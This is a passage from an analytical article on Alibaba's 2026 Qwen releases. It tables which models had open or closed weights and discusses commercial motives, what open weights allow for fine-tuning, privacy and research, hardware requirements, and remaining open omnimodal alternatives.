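The commercial motive is the best supported of these explanations because it fits Alibaba's restructuring, the other closed models released that week and similar decisions by competitors. Still, the evidence is circumstantial, and Alibaba could have had several reasons.

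### Alibaba's later releases

The company has since alternated between open and closed models:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Qwen3.6-Plus | Closed |
| 16 April | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open |
| 22 April | Qwen3.6-27B | Open |
| Between April and August | Qwen3.7-Max | Closed |
| 12 August | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Open, custom licence |
| 14 August | Qwen3.8-27B | Open, Apache 2.0 |
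| 26 August | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Open |
| 18 September | Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | Closed |
| 16 November | Qwen4-Max | Closed |
| 4 December | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Open, Apache 2.0 |

Until August, Alibaba had never released the weights of a model from its top tier, Max. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* noted that Qwen3.7-Max had closed weights, like other leading Qwen models since late 2025. The release log on GitHub lists no open Qwen3.7 models.

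Alibaba then published Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which activates 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion parameters per token. Qwen said it was bringing "a Qwen-Max-class model to open release" for the first time. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* ranks the hosted version, Qwen3.8-Max, fifth overall on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

People who download the weights get less than API customers do. Qwen describes the open version as "text-only", while the hosted one also accepts images. The open version has to reason before every answer, whereas API customers can turn reasoning off. The open version's context window is 262,144 tokens unless users extend it, compared with a million for the hosted one. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* contrasts the open version's more restrictive licence with that of the 27-billion-parameter model.

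Alibaba divided Qwen3.8-Flash in a similar way later that month. It sold the model through its API at 1 yuan per million input tokens and published weights under the name Qwen3.8-Flash-Next so that developers could try the architecture planned for Qwen4, according to OODA Loop. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, put the open model at 125 billion parameters, with 6 billion active. Enterprise DNA's model directory lists Qwen3.8-Flash under the "qwen-community-1.0" licence, with access by request.

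Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, the successor to Qwen3.5-Omni, came out in September. 凤凰网科技 reported that Alibaba open-sourced the new model's two supporting programs, but these don't contain the model itself, and there is no sign that Alibaba published the weights.

Four days later, Alibaba presented its progress on AI at its annual Apsara conference. IT168's *阿里公布全模态模型新进展，Qwen4和下代视频模型均在训练中* (2026) reports that all models in the Qwen3.8 series were open source. This is true of the main language models if one counts Flash-Next and the text-only version of Max, but apparently not of Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, which the same article presents as part of Alibaba's new range.

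In November Alibaba again withheld the weights of its top model, Qwen4-Max. It has 2.4 trillion parameters, the same total as the model Alibaba had published in August, but activates only 71 billion per token. In its launch post Alibaba promised to open smaller Qwen4 models but didn't mention publishing Max, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), an article on a Korean developer forum.

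*Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasted the model's closed release with "earlier Qwen flagships". Qwen3.8-Max did have open weights, but Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.7-Max did not. With Qwen4-Max, Alibaba therefore returned to its usual practice of keeping Max models closed, after one exception.

Alibaba kept its promise about smaller models less than three weeks later. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes a model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. The model accepts text, images and video and has a context window of more than a million tokens. It doesn't accept audio, so it isn't an open replacement for Qwen3.5-Omni.

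### Does Alibaba open small models and sell large ones?

The Qwen3.6 and Qwen4 releases fit this description well. In both, Alibaba published models of about 30 billion parameters and offered its most capable model only through its API. This makes commercial sense because developers who use a small Qwen model on their own computers may later pay Alibaba for a larger one. ChinaTalk also notes that small open models help Chinese companies win customers abroad. By September, Alibaba had published more than 460 Qwen models, with over 3 billion downloads, according to IT168.

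But size alone doesn't predict which models Alibaba will release openly. It released the weights of a model with 397 billion parameters in February and one with 2.4 trillion in August, then withheld those of another 2.4-trillion-parameter model in November. In the spring, ChinaTalk expected future Chinese open models to fall somewhat short of the country's best. The August release was an exception, although it lacked some of the hosted model's features.

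The Omni models don't fit the rule either. Alibaba withheld the weights of even Light, the smallest variant of Qwen3.5-Omni. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, from a cheaper line, is also closed, though Alibaba hasn't said how large it is.

Alibaba usually publishes the weights of its small language models, many of which can also process images. It decides case by case whether to do so for its largest language models, and when it does, the hosted version may have more features. It has not published the weights of any new omnimodal model since Qwen3-Omni in September 2025. That pattern rests on only two releases, Qwen3.5-Omni and Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, so it could change with the next one.

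Alibaba has released the weights of Qwen3-ASR, which recognizes speech, and Qwen3-TTS, which generates it, so a general refusal to publish audio models can't explain why it withheld the weights of Qwen3.5-Omni. Alibaba may see more commercial value in a single model that does both and also understands video, but it hasn't said so.

### What outsiders can't do without the weights

A hospital might want to summarise recorded consultations without sending them to another company. It could do this by running an open model on its own servers, but to use Qwen3.5-Omni it has to send the recordings to Alibaba Cloud in Beijing or Singapore and rely on Alibaba's security and contracts.

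Running an omnimodal model privately requires expensive hardware, however. For the open Qwen3-Omni, Qwen gives these minimum amounts of graphics memory, in gigabytes:

| Length of video | Instruct, with speech output | Thinking, text output only |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 78.9 | 68.7 |
| 30 seconds | 88.5 | 77.8 |
| 60 seconds | 107.7 | 95.8 |
| 120 seconds | 144.8 | 131.7 |

If Plus has about 400 billion parameters, its weights would need about 800 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. That would fill ten 80-gigabyte graphics chips, leaving no room to process input. Compressing the weights would reduce this but usually lowers quality somewhat. Many organisations that could run Qwen3-Omni therefore couldn't run Plus even if Alibaba published it. They would benefit more from the release of Light, or perhaps Flash.

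Having the weights also protects users from changes by the developer. A downloaded copy keeps working even if Alibaba withdraws the hosted model or stops supporting a dated version. This matters to companies whose products depend on one model's behaviour and to scientists who want to repeat an experiment years later.

Without the weights, outside developers also can't fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. Qwen3.5-Omni understands Greek but can't speak it. With the weights and enough recordings, a Greek company could try to train the Talker to speak it. API customers can write better prompts or supply a voice sample, but neither adds a language to the model.

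Qwen3-Omni shows what people can do with open weights. The Qwen team fine-tuned it to produce Captioner. Outside researchers turned Qwen3-Omni into a model that listens while it speaks, and others retrained it to narrow the gap between its answers to spoken and typed questions. Alibaba used the open Qwen2.5-Omni-3B to demonstrate that Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash could improve another model. Anyone with suitable hardware can attempt a similar experiment on the 3B model, but only Alibaba can attempt one on Qwen3.5-Omni, because its weights are withheld.

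Independent safety researchers can still run many tests through the API. With the weights, they could also test the model without Alibaba's filters, examine its internal activity while it processes audio, and measure how much fine-tuning it takes to remove its refusals.

The same access would help people who want to misuse the model. They could remove its refusals and run it without any company seeing their requests. Alibaba also couldn't recall the weights if someone discovered a dangerous ability after publication, because copies would remain on other people's computers. But withholding the weights does little to prevent short fake recordings, because open voice-cloning tools are already good enough to make them.

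### Open omnimodal models that remain

Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B is still the newest omnimodal model whose weights Alibaba has published. It handles far fewer spoken languages than Qwen3.5-Omni and has a much shorter context window.

The difference in quality is less consistent. In one outside test of how well models assist people, the open Qwen3-Omni did about as well as Plus, and in another it did about as well as Flash. Someone who needs a private assistant for short conversations in English or Chinese may lose little by using the older model, but it would be a poor choice for a three-hour recording.

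Other companies have released omnimodal models with open weights. MiniCPM-o 4.5 is small enough to run on a good home computer and can listen while it speaks. LongCat-Flash-Omni, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, has 560 billion parameters and is probably larger than Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. Its release in 2025 shows that a company can publish an omnimodal model this large, although few users have the hardware to run it.

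Developers who want to run newer Qwen models on their own computers can also chain together three models with open weights. Qwen3-ASR can transcribe the user's speech, Qwen4-35B-A3B can process the text along with pictures or video, and Qwen3-TTS can read the answer aloud. This chain loses the speaker's tone and the background noises.
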